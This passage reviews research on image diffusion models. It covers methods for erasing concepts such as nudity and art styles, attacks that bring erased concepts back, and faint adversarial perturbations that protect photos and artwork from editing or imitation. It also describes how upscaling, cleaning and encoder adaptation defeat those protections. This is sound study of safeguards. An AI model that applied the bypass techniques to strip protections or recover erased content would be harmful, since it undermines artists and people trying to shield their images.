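| Method | SD 1.4: absent | SD 1.4: CLIP | SD 3: absent | SD 3: CLIP |
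|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 14.2 | 25.8 | 31.4 | 25.4 |
| UCE | 68.7 | 25.7 | 35.1 | 25.4 |
| ConceptPrune | 88.2 | 25.6 | 97.8 | 15.2 |
| ESD | 86.0 | 25.0 | 95.8 | 21.4 |
| SalUn | 86.7 | 25.5 | 92.8 | 25.8 |
| CeFlune | 96.8 | 24.6 | 96.8 | 24.8 |

UCE has almost no effect on Stable Diffusion 3. ConceptPrune, which deletes individual weights, removes the concepts along with most of the model's ability to follow captions, and ESD also does considerable damage. But SalUn, which finds the weights most relevant to a concept and retrains only those, works better on Stable Diffusion 3 than on the older model, so the older methods aren't all ineffective on these transformers. Li and colleagues had to adapt these four methods to Stable Diffusion 3 themselves, and a better adaptation might do less damage. EraseAnything reached only 61.5% on Stable Diffusion 3, even though it was designed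 for Flux, another flow-matching transformer.

### Erasure by reward

*FlowErase-RL* uses reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model generates a group of images, and a reward function gives image $i$ a score $r_i$. Training makes the sampling paths with a positive advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

more likely and the others less likely, where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. The method therefore needs no example of the correct output, only a way to compare images.

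To remove nudity, the reward is

$$r = N - 2S + \mathrm{CLIP}(\text{image},\ \text{prompt without the concept})$$

where $N$ and $S$ are a detector's scores for "neutral" and "sensitive". An image with $N=0.9$ and $S=0.1$ gets 0.7 from the first two terms, and one with the scores reversed gets −1.7. The CLIP term rewards the model for still drawing the rest of the scene. For objects and styles, this term is the whole reward.

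A second reward protects content unrelated to the erased concept. It scores how well an image matches an unrelated prompt and subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference image. Each training batch uses one of the two rewards, chosen at random. The share of batches using the second reward grows by 5 percentage points when the running average of the removal reward reaches 0.7, and shrinks by the same amount when that average drops below 0.4.

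The main tests used FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast version of Flux, with 12 sampling steps. On the 4,703 prompts of I2P, a benchmark for inappropriate images, a separate detector found 602 exposed body parts before erasure and 53 afterwards, compared with 419 after ESD and 360 after EraseAnything. FID on ordinary captions stayed about the same (21.98 before, 21.27 after), and the CLIP score rose from 31.33 to 32.57. That rise doesn't necessarily mean better images, because the training rewarded high CLIP scores.

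In separate tests on ten object classes, the erased object kept on average 0.77% of its original recognition rate, while the other nine kept 98.1%. The test prompt, "an image of a" followed by the object's name, closely resembles the training prompts, so these figures are weak evidence of how the model handles indirect descriptions. The second reward was also essential for removing gas pumps, the only object in the ablation. Without it, 88.8% of the recognition rate remained, compared with 0% for the full method. This is odd, since nothing in the second reward discourages gas pumps.

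*FlowErase-RL* reports an average attack success rate of 8.73% across seven prompt sets. One of these is the plain I2P set with no attack, but excluding it barely changes the average (8.7%). The rate is the number of detections after erasure divided by the number before, on the same prompts. This suggests that the attack prompts came from fixed lists and were not fitted to the erased model, and fixed lists are usually easier to withstand.

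The same method erased nudity even more thoroughly from Stable Diffusion 1.4, cutting detections from 743 to 29, but FID rose from 34.9 to 56.4. *FlowErase-RL* suggests that concepts are easier to erase from smaller models, but that these models are also easier to damage.

### Erasing many concepts at once

Using *FlowErase-RL* to erase several objects at once degrades the model. With five objects erased, the remaining classes kept only 71.3% of their recognition rate, and with ten, FID was 75.1, against 43.6 for the unmodified model. *FlowErase-OPD* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains one *FlowErase-RL* expert for each of twelve concepts (nudity, Van Gogh's style and the ten objects) and distils them all into a single LoRA, a small set of extra weights added to the original model.

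The student generates an image by following its own sampling path. At every state it reaches, training compares its next step with the step that the expert for that concept would take from the same point. With Euler steps of length $h$, the two next states differ by $h$ times the difference in velocity, so the loss is

$$\frac{h^2}{2}\sum_{k}\big\|v_{\text{student}}(x_k) - v_{\text{expert}}(x_k)\big\|^2$$

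Training on the student's own states matters because small early errors can take the student to states that the expert's path never visits. If training used only the expert's path, the student would never learn what to do there.

A thirteenth teacher, the original model, supplies the correct behaviour for ordinary captions. Adding this teacher without other changes made erasure worse, raising the remaining nudity from 11.3% to 32.6%, since ordinary captions also describe people. Sun and colleagues fixed this by training more on the concepts with the highest loss and adjusting the original model's share according to the concept with the highest loss.

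The resulting module averaged 6.08% on the same seven prompt sets, compared with 8.73% for the nudity expert and 23.8% for *FlowErase-RL* applied to all twelve concepts at once. It averaged about 5.3% on the six attack sets alone. On plain I2P prompts it did slightly worse than the expert, with 66 detections instead of 53, but a gap this small means little because the two papers report different counts for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 (743 and 621).

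The main results also seem to come from two versions of the model. Sun and colleagues report 10.96% remaining nudity and 0.62% remaining objects for the full method. In their comparison of training lengths, the nudity figure comes from 1,000 epochs and the object figure from 4,000, when remaining nudity was 12.79%. Image quality held up well on ordinary captions, with an FID of 42.1. But they don't report whether the model could still generate other objects, saying that all ten test objects were erased. They could have tested other classes with the same classifier, which would have been useful because earlier attempts to erase many concepts had failed to preserve the others.

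### Changing only the layers that respond

CeFlune, the method from Li and colleagues, first identifies the linear layers that respond to the concept. It runs the model with the concept's name and with an empty prompt, and records each layer's response at every sampling step, averaged over 60 random seeds. A layer counts as concept-responsive if its two response curves show no significant rank correlation. For parachutes in Stable Diffusion 1.4, this selected six layers, which together hold about 1% of the model's parameters.

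Training then changes only these layers. It moves their predictions towards ESD's target $p^*$, preserves the part of the prediction unrelated to the concept, and brings the layers' responses closer to those for an empty prompt. Another loss term penalises any remaining movement from the empty-prompt prediction towards the concept. This term matters most. Without it, the share of images free of the concept fell from 96.8% to 71.6%.

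The choice of layers also matters, since the same training on an equal number of random layers reached only 67.1%. But the selection is noisy, as the layers selected with 20 seeds and those selected with 60 overlapped by an average of 45% (shared layers divided by all layers in either set). A missing correlation can come from measurement noise as well as from a real response to the concept.

CeFlune reached 93.2% on Flux, but only 76.8% on Stable Diffusion 2 and 74.6% on SDXL, which are both U-Net diffusion models, so the U-Net isn't always the easier case. Erasing five concepts together from Stable Diffusion 1.4 lowered the average from 96.2% to 83.9%. Erasing Van Gogh's style also affected nearby concepts. Five other painters' styles were missing from 22.8% of the images that should have shown them, up from 6.2%, while unrelated objects were missing from 3.0%, up from 0.7%.

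Li and colleagues ran their attacks only on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Averaged over five attacks, the erased concept came back in 23.7% of trials for CeFlune, 28.1% for STEREO, a method designed to withstand attacks, and 52.7% for ESD. The most successful attack on CeFlune worked 45.0% of the time. These rates aren't comparable with the 6% to 9% for the FlowErase methods, because Li and colleagues counted successful trials, while the FlowErase papers counted detections relative to the original model. Several of Li and colleagues' attacks also had full access to the erased model. The lower FlowErase rates therefore don't show that concepts are harder to recover from flow-matching models, and an attacker with full access to an erased Flux model might do much better than 9%.

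## How can faint changes to an image stop a model from editing or imitating it?

The attacks in the last two sections harm the person who uses the generator. When the input is somebody else's picture, the same techniques can protect the person it shows or the artist who made it. Suppose a woman posts a portrait of herself, and a stranger uses an editing model to place her in a scene she was never in. If she added a protective perturbation before posting, the edit may fail or show somebody else.

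The owner has to alter the picture before she knows which prompt, starting noise or model someone else will use on it. Once others have saved copies, she can't update them or stop anyone from compressing or cleaning them. An untargeted attack is enough, though, because almost any bad output serves her purpose.

A model can edit a single picture by using it directly during generation, but imitating a subject or style usually takes several pictures, which the model must first learn from. Textual inversion keeps the generator's weights fixed and searches for a new word vector that reproduces the subject or style of the pictures. DreamBooth retrains the generator on a few photographs until a rare keyword such as "sks" stands for the person in them.

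### Moving the encoder's output

A latent diffusion model receives a source image $s$ only as the latent array $\mathcal{E}(s)$ that its encoder produces, so the owner can attack the encoder alone. The targeted version chooses an unhelpful latent $z^*$, for example that of a plain grey image, and solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\mathcal{E}(s+\delta) - z^*\|^2$$

The untargeted version maximises $\|\mathcal{E}(s+\delta) - \mathcal{E}(s)\|^2$ instead. Neither formula contains a prompt, a time or a noise array, so the owner doesn't have to guess any of them. Each PGD step needs only one forward and one backward pass through the encoder. However, a large distance between latents doesn't guarantee a large effect on the edit, and a model with a different encoder may be unaffected.

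*VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) explains that PhotoGuard's encoder attack is targeted and that EditShield uses an untargeted attack. PhotoGuard also has a stronger attack that computes gradients through the generation process, which has the memory requirements described in the second section.

### Raising the denoising loss

AdvDM attacks the denoiser. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, look for the image within the budget that the model considers least probable. They can't compute this probability $p$ directly, so they raise the training loss at random times, as the second section described. For a latent diffusion model that predicts noise, and with $z = \mathcal{E}(s+\delta)$, this means maximising

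$$\mathbb{E}_{t,e}\,\big\|e - e_\theta(a_t z + s_t e,\; t)\big\|^2$$

with the mixing weights $a_t$ and $s_t$ from the first section. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start from the original picture.
2. Draw a random time and random noise, and mix the noise into the current picture's latent.
3. Let the denoiser predict the noise, and measure its squared error.
4. Take one PGD step on the pixel values to raise this error, then return to step 2 with a new time and new noise.

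Liang and colleagues use 40 steps of 1/255. The gradient from one draw is very noisy, so the method relies on averaging over many steps. Suppose raising a certain pixel value helps in 60% of draws. Before clipping, 40 independent steps then raise it by 8/255 on average. But a value with no preferred direction also drifts by about 6/255 at random, so some of the allowed change to the image does not help protect it.

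The full training loss is also only an upper limit on $-\log p$, so raising the loss doesn't guarantee that the probability $p$ falls. The case for AdvDM is therefore mainly empirical. Liang and colleagues test it on textual inversion of objects and art styles, and on ordinary image-to-image generation. They count poor output, as measured by FID and a related score, as successful protection.

Other well-known methods use variations of these two objectives:

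| Method | Use it should prevent | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | Editing | Move the latent, or the finished edit, towards a target |
| EditShield | Editing by instruction | Push the latent away from the original |
| AdvDM | Imitation and editing | Raise the denoising loss |
| Mist | Imitation and editing | Move the latent towards a target, optionally with AdvDM's loss |
| Glaze | Imitation of an artist's style | Move the picture's features towards those of the same picture in another style |
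| Anti-DreamBooth | Fine-tuning on a person's photographs | Raise the denoising loss of a model that is itself being fine-tuned |

DreamBooth retrains a model's weights, so a perturbation that works only on the original weights could stop working during training. Anti-DreamBooth therefore alternates between fine-tuning a stand-in model and updating the perturbation against it. Glaze protects an artist's own pictures, while the related tool Nightshade tries to corrupt the generator's training.

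### Which part of a latent diffusion model is weakest?

An early comparison, *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023), attacked eight components of Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately. Each attack maximised the distance between a component's output for the perturbed picture and its output for the original. The budget was 0.1, with 15 PGD steps of 0.01, and the test set had 100 photographs with five editing prompts each. The table gives the CLIP scores of the edited images, multiplied by 100:

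| Component attacked | CLIP score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.74 |
| None, random noise added | 34.18 |
| Encoder | 33.82 |
| Cross-attention | 34.48 |
| Self-attention | 32.37 |
| Feed-forward layers | 31.72 |
| Residual blocks | 29.89 |
| Decoder | 34.14 |

The U-Net's residual blocks, which are convolutional layers, were the most vulnerable. Attacking cross-attention did less damage than random noise. The study suggests that the prompt dominates the cross-attention layers, so changing the image has little effect on them. It also claims that every attack beat random noise, but its own figures for cross-attention and for a small layer after the encoder contradict this.

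The study also measured structural similarity (SSIM) between edits of the clean and perturbed images. Random noise alone lowered SSIM from 1.00 to 0.20, although the edits still matched their prompts almost as well as before. A low SSIM between two edits is therefore poor evidence of protection.

An owner needs the perturbation to work for unknown prompts and models. In the study, a residual-block attack optimised for one prompt also worked on another prompt for the same picture, giving a CLIP score of 28.27, even lower than on the original prompt.

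Perturbations transferred unevenly between models. Attacking the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 2.1 directly lowered its score by 4.05 points, and perturbations made on version 1.5 lowered it by 3.55. But perturbations made on 2.1 lowered the score of 1.5 by only 0.80 points, compared with 4.85 for a direct attack and 0.56 for random noise. InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits images from written instructions, also resisted perturbations made on other models.

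The study concludes that version 2 inherited the flaws of version 1 and added new ones, because it assumes that each version continues the training of the one before. But Stability AI trained version 2 from scratch with a different text encoder, so it couldn't have inherited flaws through the weights. Similar architecture and training data are more likely to explain the shared flaws, though they don't explain why transfer works so much better in one direction.

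The attacks did much less damage to inpainting, where the model keeps a masked region and repaints the rest. Attacking the encoder lowered the CLIP score from 34.4 to 33.04, slightly more than attacking the residual blocks, which lowered it to 33.44. The best target therefore depends on how the model uses the picture.

### Blocking only harmful edits

All of these methods also spoil edits that the owner would welcome, such as turning a portrait into a cartoon. Shen, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *TarPro*, try to block only harmful ones. Let $g(s, y)$ be the result of editing picture $s$ with prompt $y$. They pair each harmful prompt $y_h$ with a version $y_n$ from which the harmful part is missing, for example "make her wear a hat" instead of "make her naked and wear a hat". They then minimise

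$$\sum \|g(s+\delta, y_h) - g(s, y_n)\|^2 \;+\; 0.1 \sum \|g(s+\delta, y_n) - g(s, y_n)\|^2$$

The first sum makes a harmful request produce the harmless edit, and the second keeps harmless requests working. This is possible in principle because the output depends on the picture and the prompt together, so a perturbation can change the output greatly with one prompt and hardly at all with another.

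TarPro trains on 30 harmful and 10 harmless prompts, using a four-step sampler to keep the calculation affordable. A small transformer produces the perturbation. Its last operation is $\epsilon\tanh(\cdot)$, which keeps every change within the budget of 8/255. The tests used pictures of synthetic people from Midjourney, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts per picture, on three diffusion editors. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests whose output a safety classifier flagged:

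| Protection | InstructPix2Pix | MagicBrush | HQ-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 51.4 | 47.4 |
| AdvDM | 39.0 | 27.0 | 34.3 |
| PhotoGuard | 33.6 | 48.0 | 85.3 |
| Mist | 43.0 | 48.5 | 51.5 |
| EditShield | 49.4 | 24.5 | 23.7 |
| TarPro | 9.9 | 9.5 | 11.1 |

Harmless edits of the protected picture also stayed closer to the same edits of the unprotected one. On InstructPix2Pix, the SSIM between them was 0.88, against 0.72 for AdvDM, the best of the other methods. Nearly all of the protection comes from the first sum in the objective. On HQ-Edit, the second sum alone left 42.9% of outputs flagged. Adding the first sum lowered this to 12.3% with ordinary PGD, and the transformer lowered it slightly further, to 11.1%.

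The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, which are designed to make any edit useless. The classifier doesn't measure whether the flagged image is convincing or still shows the same person, so PhotoGuard's 85.3% on HQ-Edit may partly come from the classifier flagging badly distorted images.

A more basic problem is deciding which edits are harmful. TarPro targets nudity and violence and allows other edits by design. But Grebe and colleagues point out that a harmless instruction can become harmful when applied to a particular person. For example, someone could edit a man into a nightclub to make his wife believe he was there.

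### Editors that read the picture as context

In ordinary image-to-image generation, the source picture supplies the starting point. The model adds noise to its latent and then removes the noise under a new prompt. Newer editors such as FLUX.1 Kontext, a flow-matching transformer, work differently. The output starts from pure noise, and the source picture stays beside it as context throughout sampling. At every step the transformer processes one long list of tokens,

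$$[\text{prompt};\ \text{canvas};\ \text{source}]$$

where the canvas is the unfinished output. Only the canvas changes from one sampling step to the next. It takes what it needs from the source through attention, so the model can move a person into an entirely new scene after seeing a single photograph.

This weakens AdvDM's approach, because the training loss now measures the error on the canvas instead of the source picture. Shen, Cui and Yang (2025), in *DeContext as Defense*, tried maximising the flow-matching loss on FLUX.1 Kontext. The output showed mild blur and odd lighting, but the face remained recognisable. On 50 people from the VGGFace2 dataset, a face-recognition similarity score fell only from 0.78 to 0.60. When they switched off the attention from canvas to source inside the model, the output depended only on the prompt, which showed that the face reaches the output through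 this attention.

DeContext tries to get the same effect by changing only the image. For each canvas token, it sums the attention weights on all source tokens. It averages these sums over tokens, attention heads and layers to get the source's average share of attention, $r$, and uses PGD to maximise $1-r$. Each of the 800 steps uses new canvas noise and an editing prompt drawn from a set of 60. DeContext uses only times very close to $t=0$, when the source influences the output most, and only the first 26 of the 38 later transformer blocks.

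With a budget of 0.1, DeContext lowered the similarity score to 0.16 on VGGFace2 and from 0.79 to 0.12 on CelebA-HQ, another set of faces. The paper doesn't state the pixel scale, so this budget could be about 26/255 (if values run from 0 to 1) or about 13/255 (if they run from −1 to 1). Halving the budget raised the VGGFace2 score to 0.40, so protection weakens considerably when the change has to be fainter. Scores on a second transformer editor, Step1X-Edit, were similar, between 0.08 and 0.17.

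FaceLock, a protection designed for InstructPix2Pix, reached 0.19 on VGGFace2 but only 0.51 on CelebA-HQ. Anti-DreamBooth and AdvDM scored between 0.20 and 0.36 with the same prompt, but Shen, Cui and Yang tested them on DreamBooth, so the scores don't compare protections on the same model. With Anti-DreamBooth, a detector found no face in about three quarters of the images, whereas with DeContext the model usually produced a realistic portrait of somebody else.

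The evidence that DeContext works for unknown prompts is weaker than it looks. One of the four extra test prompts, "Add glasses to this person", is also in the pool of 60, and two others closely resemble prompts in it. The fourth, about looking at a mirror, has no close match and gave the weakest protection, with a score of 0.36. DeContext also failed on a prompt that moved a person into a mountain hiking scene. Shen, Cui and Yang explain that the model already pays little attention to the source in such cases, so there is little to suppress. But the person stayed recognisable, so that little attention must have carried enough information to preserve their likeness.

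### Spreading the attention

VETO, the method from Grebe and colleagues, makes the attention indiscriminate. Let $a_j$ be the weight that one canvas token gives to source token $j$. VETO maximises the entropy

$$-\sum_j a_j \log a_j$$

summed over all canvas tokens, together with the same quantity for attention from the source to the canvas. Suppose a canvas token puts a weight of 0.4 on the one source token that shows an eye. The entropy is 0.37. Spreading the same weight evenly over four source tokens raises it to 0.92, and the canvas then receives a mixture in which the eye is only a quarter. DeContext would prefer to lower the weight on the eye token to 0.1. That reduces the entropy to 0.23, and later layers may still be able to recover the eye, because everything the canvas receives from the source still describes it.

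The real canvas depends on a prompt that the owner doesn't know. VETO therefore uses an empty prompt and builds a substitute canvas from the protected picture,

$$c_t = t\,\mathcal{E}(s+\delta) + (1-t)\,e$$

It calculates gradients only through this canvas and treats the source tokens as fixed. The standard version takes 100 steps of 2/255, averaging over ten timesteps at each step.

Grebe and colleagues tested it on FLUX.2, with 32 billion parameters, and FIBO-Edit, with 8 billion, both flow-matching transformers. Their benchmark has 300 synthetic pictures with instructions, half of which change something within the scene while the other half move the subject to a new one. People who didn't know which method had protected the picture judged whether each edit followed the instruction, preserved identity, and was free of major unwanted changes and defects. The table shows the percentage of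 successful edits, with budgets in units of 1/255:

| Protection | FLUX.2: budget | Same scene | New scene | FIBO-Edit: budget | Same scene | New scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 89.3 | 88.7 | 0 | 86.0 | 58.7 |
| PhotoGuard (encoder) | 12 | 11.3 | 7.3 | 32 | 59.3 | 41.3 |
| EditShield | 8 | 13.3 | 6.0 | 32 | 38.0 | 29.3 |
| DeContext | 32 | 38.0 | 50.7 | 16 | 20.0 | 34.7 |
| VETO | 4 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 12 | 12.7 | 16.7 |

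The budgets differ because each method got the one that gave the best trade-off between protection and visible damage to the picture. VETO's main advantage on FLUX.2 is that it needs a much fainter change. Encoder attacks protected almost as well as VETO on FLUX.2, and better than DeContext, which contradicts the claim by Shen, Cui and Yang that older protections are useless against transformer editors. But encoder attacks were far less effective on FIBO-Edit, even at 32/255. DeContext protected better than VETO on another benchmark, AnyEdit, where 17.3% of edits with FIBO-Edit succeeded against DeContext and 22.0% against VETO, though DeContext changed the picture more.

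The table also understates what DeContext can do, because Grebe and colleagues ran it for 100 steps instead of its usual 800. In a smaller test on 30 pictures, raising the steps to 800 lowered the success rate of FLUX.2 edits at 32/255 from 40.0% to 6.7%. VETO also reached 6.7%, with 100 steps at 4/255. LPIPS, a measure of visible difference based on a neural network's features, was 0.51 for DeContext's pictures and 0.04 for VETO's. On FIBO-Edit, more steps had mixed effects for both methods.

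VETO's entropy objective accounts for only part of its advantage. When Grebe and colleagues replaced it with DeContext's principle of suppressing attention and kept the rest of VETO, the share of edits that an automatic judge accepted rose by 5 percentage points on FLUX.2 and 19 on FIBO-Edit. Sending the gradients through the source tokens instead of the substitute canvas raised that share by 19 points on FLUX.2 and made no difference on FIBO-Edit. So on FLUX.2, the way VETO calculates its gradients seems to matter more than its objective.

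A stranger can also try again with different noise. On FLUX.2, the automatic judge accepted 3.3% of single edits to pictures protected by VETO, but when each picture was edited five times, at least one attempt succeeded for 7.3% of them. With DeContext, five attempts raised the rate from 31.3% to 51.7%. On 40 real photographs, VETO reduced successful edits from 75.0% to 2.5%, or one photograph.

Perturbations made on one version of FLUX.2 also worked on related models. On a much smaller one, they reduced the share of successful edits from 70.0% to 4.3%. To protect against both FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit, Grebe and colleagues optimised one perturbation on the two models together. With a perturbation budget of 12/255 and 200 optimisation steps, the edit success rate fell to 1.7% on FLUX.2 and 7.7% on FIBO-Edit.

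None of these experiments attacked a closed commercial editor. Grebe and colleagues used Google's Gemini models only to create pictures and judge edits. They concentrate on open models because anyone can run them without moderation, while a hosted service can refuse a request. Shen, Cui and Yang leave protection against black-box editors to future work. The closest evidence for closed editors comes from transferring perturbations between open models, which worked within the FLUX.2 family but poorly between Stable Diffusion and InstructPix2Pix. Image owners therefore have little reason to rely on these perturbations against a closed editor with an unknown architecture.

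## Do protective image changes survive resizing, compression and cleaning?

Someone who wants to fool a classifier can usually study its defences and adapt to them. An image's owner, by contrast, must choose a protective perturbation before others respond to it, and the model someone later uses on the image may not exist yet. *BlurGuard* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) points out that cleaning methods too weak to defend classifiers have therefore become strong attacks on image protection.

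Ideally, the owner of a picture $s$ would solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \min_{c,\,m}\; H\big(m(c(s+\delta))\big)$$

where $c$ is the processing, $m$ is the editing model, and $H$ measures how badly the edit fails. But she can only calculate the minimum over processing and models she knows about. Suppose her protection withstands each of seven cleaning methods on 80% of pictures, and that the failures are independent. It then withstands all seven on only $0.8^7 \approx 21\%$ of pictures. Real failures overlap, so the true figure would be higher, but it can't exceed the figure for the best cleaning method.

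Not all of this processing is hostile. Websites compress uploads to save space, and editing models shrink large photographs before they do anything else.

### The dispute over artists' tools

In 2024, Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr tested popular protections for artists in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*. They found that simple, readily available processing, such as image upscaling, was enough to let people imitate a protected artist's style. Their user study indicated that every protection tested was easy to bypass. They concluded that the tools give artists a false sense of security and called for non-technological solutions.

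Glaze's developers confirmed that the strongest of these methods had a significant effect on version 1 of their tool and some effect on version 2.0. In response, they released version 2.1, with example images to show that it held up better. They also argued that heavy cleaning removes part of the style along with the perturbation, because it replaces much of the original picture with content generated by a model. They said this affects textured art most, while flat, smooth styles such as anime are easier to clean and imitate. However, their first tests used their own version of the cleaning method, and they acknowledged that the code Hönig and colleagues later shared produced better images, which weakens the argument somewhat.

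The two sides also disagree about whether imperfect protection is worth having. The Glaze team compares its tool to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. The comparison only partly works, because an updated virus scanner protects the computer from then on, while an updated Glaze does nothing for pictures that others have already copied. Artists can still protect new work with the latest version and replace old files on their own sites. Those who would have posted the work anyway probably lose little by using Glaze, but those who post only because they trust it could lose a lot.

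After version 2.1, the University of Cambridge announced that an international group of researchers had found critical weaknesses in Glaze and Nightshade, which people had downloaded almost nine million times in total. According to the group, neither tool can reliably stop models from training on artists' work.

### Does protection disrupt editing in the first place?

Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025), in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, tested protected pictures without cleaning them first. They used PhotoGuard to protect photographs from Flickr8k, a set of captioned pictures, and then edited them with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each photograph had two new captions. The close caption changed a few details of the original, for example replacing "A young girl in a pink dress going into a wooden cabin" with a boy in a blue shirt going into a brick house. The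 distant caption described something unrelated, such as two cats on a couch.

They scored how well each edit matched its caption, using CLIP-S, a version of the CLIP score, and PAC-S++, a related score designed to agree better with human judgement. If $A$ is the score, the effect of protection is

$$\frac{A(\text{protected edit}) - A(\text{unprotected edit})}{A(\text{unprotected edit})}$$

A working protection should make this negative. Tang and colleagues found that the average change was positive for both kinds of caption, on both scores. They also asked the model to change pictures to another artistic style. The table shows the percentage of pictures for which protection left the score unchanged or raised it:

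| Protection | Edit | CLIP-S | PAC-S++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | Close caption | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| PhotoGuard | Distant caption | 61.5 | 67.8 |
| PhotoGuard | New style, photographs | 77.5 | 68.4 |
| Mist | New style, artworks | 54.2 | 56.9 |
| Glaze | New style, artworks | 54.1 | 56.9 |

A protection with no effect would give about 50%, so the figures for Mist and Glaze show almost no effect. Tang and colleagues say the scores rose because the perturbation makes the latent noisier, and the model replaces noisy areas with new content that follows the prompt. The scores also rose when they used random Gaussian noise instead of PhotoGuard, so on this measure PhotoGuard behaved much like ordinary noise.

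This is good evidence that the editor kept working, but weaker evidence that the owner was unprotected. If the model turns the girl at the cabin into two cats, a higher score may only mean that less of the girl remains, which is what the owner wants. Tang and colleagues consider an edit successful if it follows the prompt and keeps some content from the source, but their scores measure only how well it follows the prompt. The close captions show the smaller effect, and they are more informative here because a stranger who wants to alter a scene usually wants to keep most of it.

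The direction of the effect is also unclear. In the component-by-component comparison from the previous section, attacking the encoder of the same model lowered the CLIP score slightly, and so did random noise. The two studies used different photographs and prompts, and possibly different perturbation budgets. In both, the edits still matched their prompts about as well as before.

### Adapting the model to protected pictures

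Someone can adapt the model to a protected picture instead of cleaning the picture. In *CAT*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) first investigated why protection interferes with fine-tuning. The generator may be unable to learn from protected pictures, or it may learn them well but from a latent array that no longer describes the picture correctly.

One study fine-tuned a model on a single picture until the model had memorised it, then generated an image with the training prompt and compared its latent with the one used for training. The model reproduced the latents of protected pictures about as accurately as those of clean ones, so it had learned what it was given, and the problem was in the encoder's output. In all nine protection settings in the study, the protective changes also shifted the encoder's latents further from the clean ones than random noise of the same size did.

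CAT therefore adds small trainable modules to the autoencoder and trains them to reconstruct the protected pictures correctly. The perturbation stays in the picture, but it no longer distorts the latent as much. Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with DreamBooth on faces protected with a budget of 16/255 (for Glaze, its strongest setting). Their face similarity score multiplies the share of images in which a detector finds a face by the average similarity to the real person:

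| Protection | CelebA-HQ: before | CelebA-HQ: with CAT | VGGFace2: before | VGGFace2: with CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mist | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| AdvDM | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Glaze | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| MetaCloak | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

MetaCloak's designers had already optimised this protection to survive random image transformations. The protections differed greatly before adaptation, when Mist seemed by far the best, but the differences nearly disappeared afterwards. A ranking based on an unmodified model can therefore be a poor guide to which protection is hardest to defeat.

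Adapting only the decoder had little effect, as expected if the encoder's output is the problem. But the experiment used only five people from each dataset. The results also include no score for unprotected pictures, so they don't show whether CAT fully restored the likeness. The evidence on artistic style is much weaker. It consists of example pictures in the style of Claude Monet, whom Stable Diffusion can probably imitate without any new training. The study didn't test protections such as DeContext and VETO, which target attention inside newer editors.

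### Shaping the frequencies of the change

Any image can be described as a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as the shading of a sky, and high frequencies carry changes from one pixel to the next. In natural photographs, power falls steeply as frequency rises, roughly as one over the frequency squared. PGD doesn't constrain its changes to follow this pattern, so it tends to produce fine-grained noise with far more high-frequency power than natural photographs have. JPEG compression and many cleaning methods remove this kind of detail because it is unlikely to belong to the picture.

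BlurGuard, the method from Kim and colleagues, blurs the perturbation but not the picture. A segmentation model divides the picture into regions such as the subject and background. With $M_j$ marking region $j$ and $B_j$ blurring the perturbation with that region's own strength, the protected picture is

$$\hat s = s + \sum_j M_j\, B_j(\delta)$$

The method then has two stages:

1. It starts with random noise and adjusts the blur strengths to minimise $\max_b |\log (P_b(\hat s)/P_b(s))|$, where $P_b$ is the average power in frequency band $b$. Only the band that deviates most counts. A band with twice its original power, for example, contributes $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.
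2. It fixes the blur strengths and optimises $\delta$ by PGD against the encoder, as PhotoGuard does, with the same frequency measure as a penalty.

Different regions need different blur because fur or grass can hide fine noise that would stand out in a clear sky.

Kim and colleagues tested seven kinds of cleaning, from compression and upscaling to methods that use a diffusion model, and recorded the weakest protection that remained. The table gives results for 80 pictures edited with Stable Diffusion 1.4, at a perturbation budget of 16/255. FID here compares edits of protected and unprotected pictures, so higher values mean more disruption. SDS is related to AdvDM but takes less compute.

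| Protection | FID, no cleaning | FID, worst case after cleaning | Visible change (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 202.0 | 92.2 | 0.34 |
| AdvDM | 255.6 | 98.3 | 0.36 |
| Mist | 233.7 | 91.0 | 0.35 |
| SDS | 189.0 | 91.5 | 0.30 |
| BlurGuard | 116.2 | 107.9 | 0.21 |

BlurGuard keeps 92.9% of its effect after cleaning, compared with 38.5% to 48.4% for the other methods. This comparison overstates BlurGuard's advantage, because its effect before cleaning is by far the weakest. After cleaning, its FID is only about 10% higher than AdvDM's, and without cleaning, it protects far less than AdvDM by this measure. Its clearer advantage is that its changes to the image are less visible.

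Most other results also favour BlurGuard. For inpainting, its worst-case FID was 162.9, against 133.8 for SDS, the next best, though AdvDM's change was less visible than BlurGuard's (0.06 against 0.11). For instruction-based editing with InstructPix2Pix, BlurGuard reached 138.2, against 123.5 for Mist. Applying the same blurring to Mist's objective raised the worst-case FID on the 80 pictures from 91.0 to 137.9, but applying it to AdvDM's objective raised it only from 98.3 to 101.8.

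BlurGuard's advantage almost vanished when the budget was halved to 8/255, where its FID was 84.4 and AdvDM's was 83.3. The advantage was also small on two flow-matching models. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, BlurGuard scored 125.3 and PhotoGuard scored 121.6. On FLUX.1-dev, BlurGuard scored 85.2 and Mist scored 84.1. FID is unreliable with so few images, so differences this small are weak evidence of an advantage.

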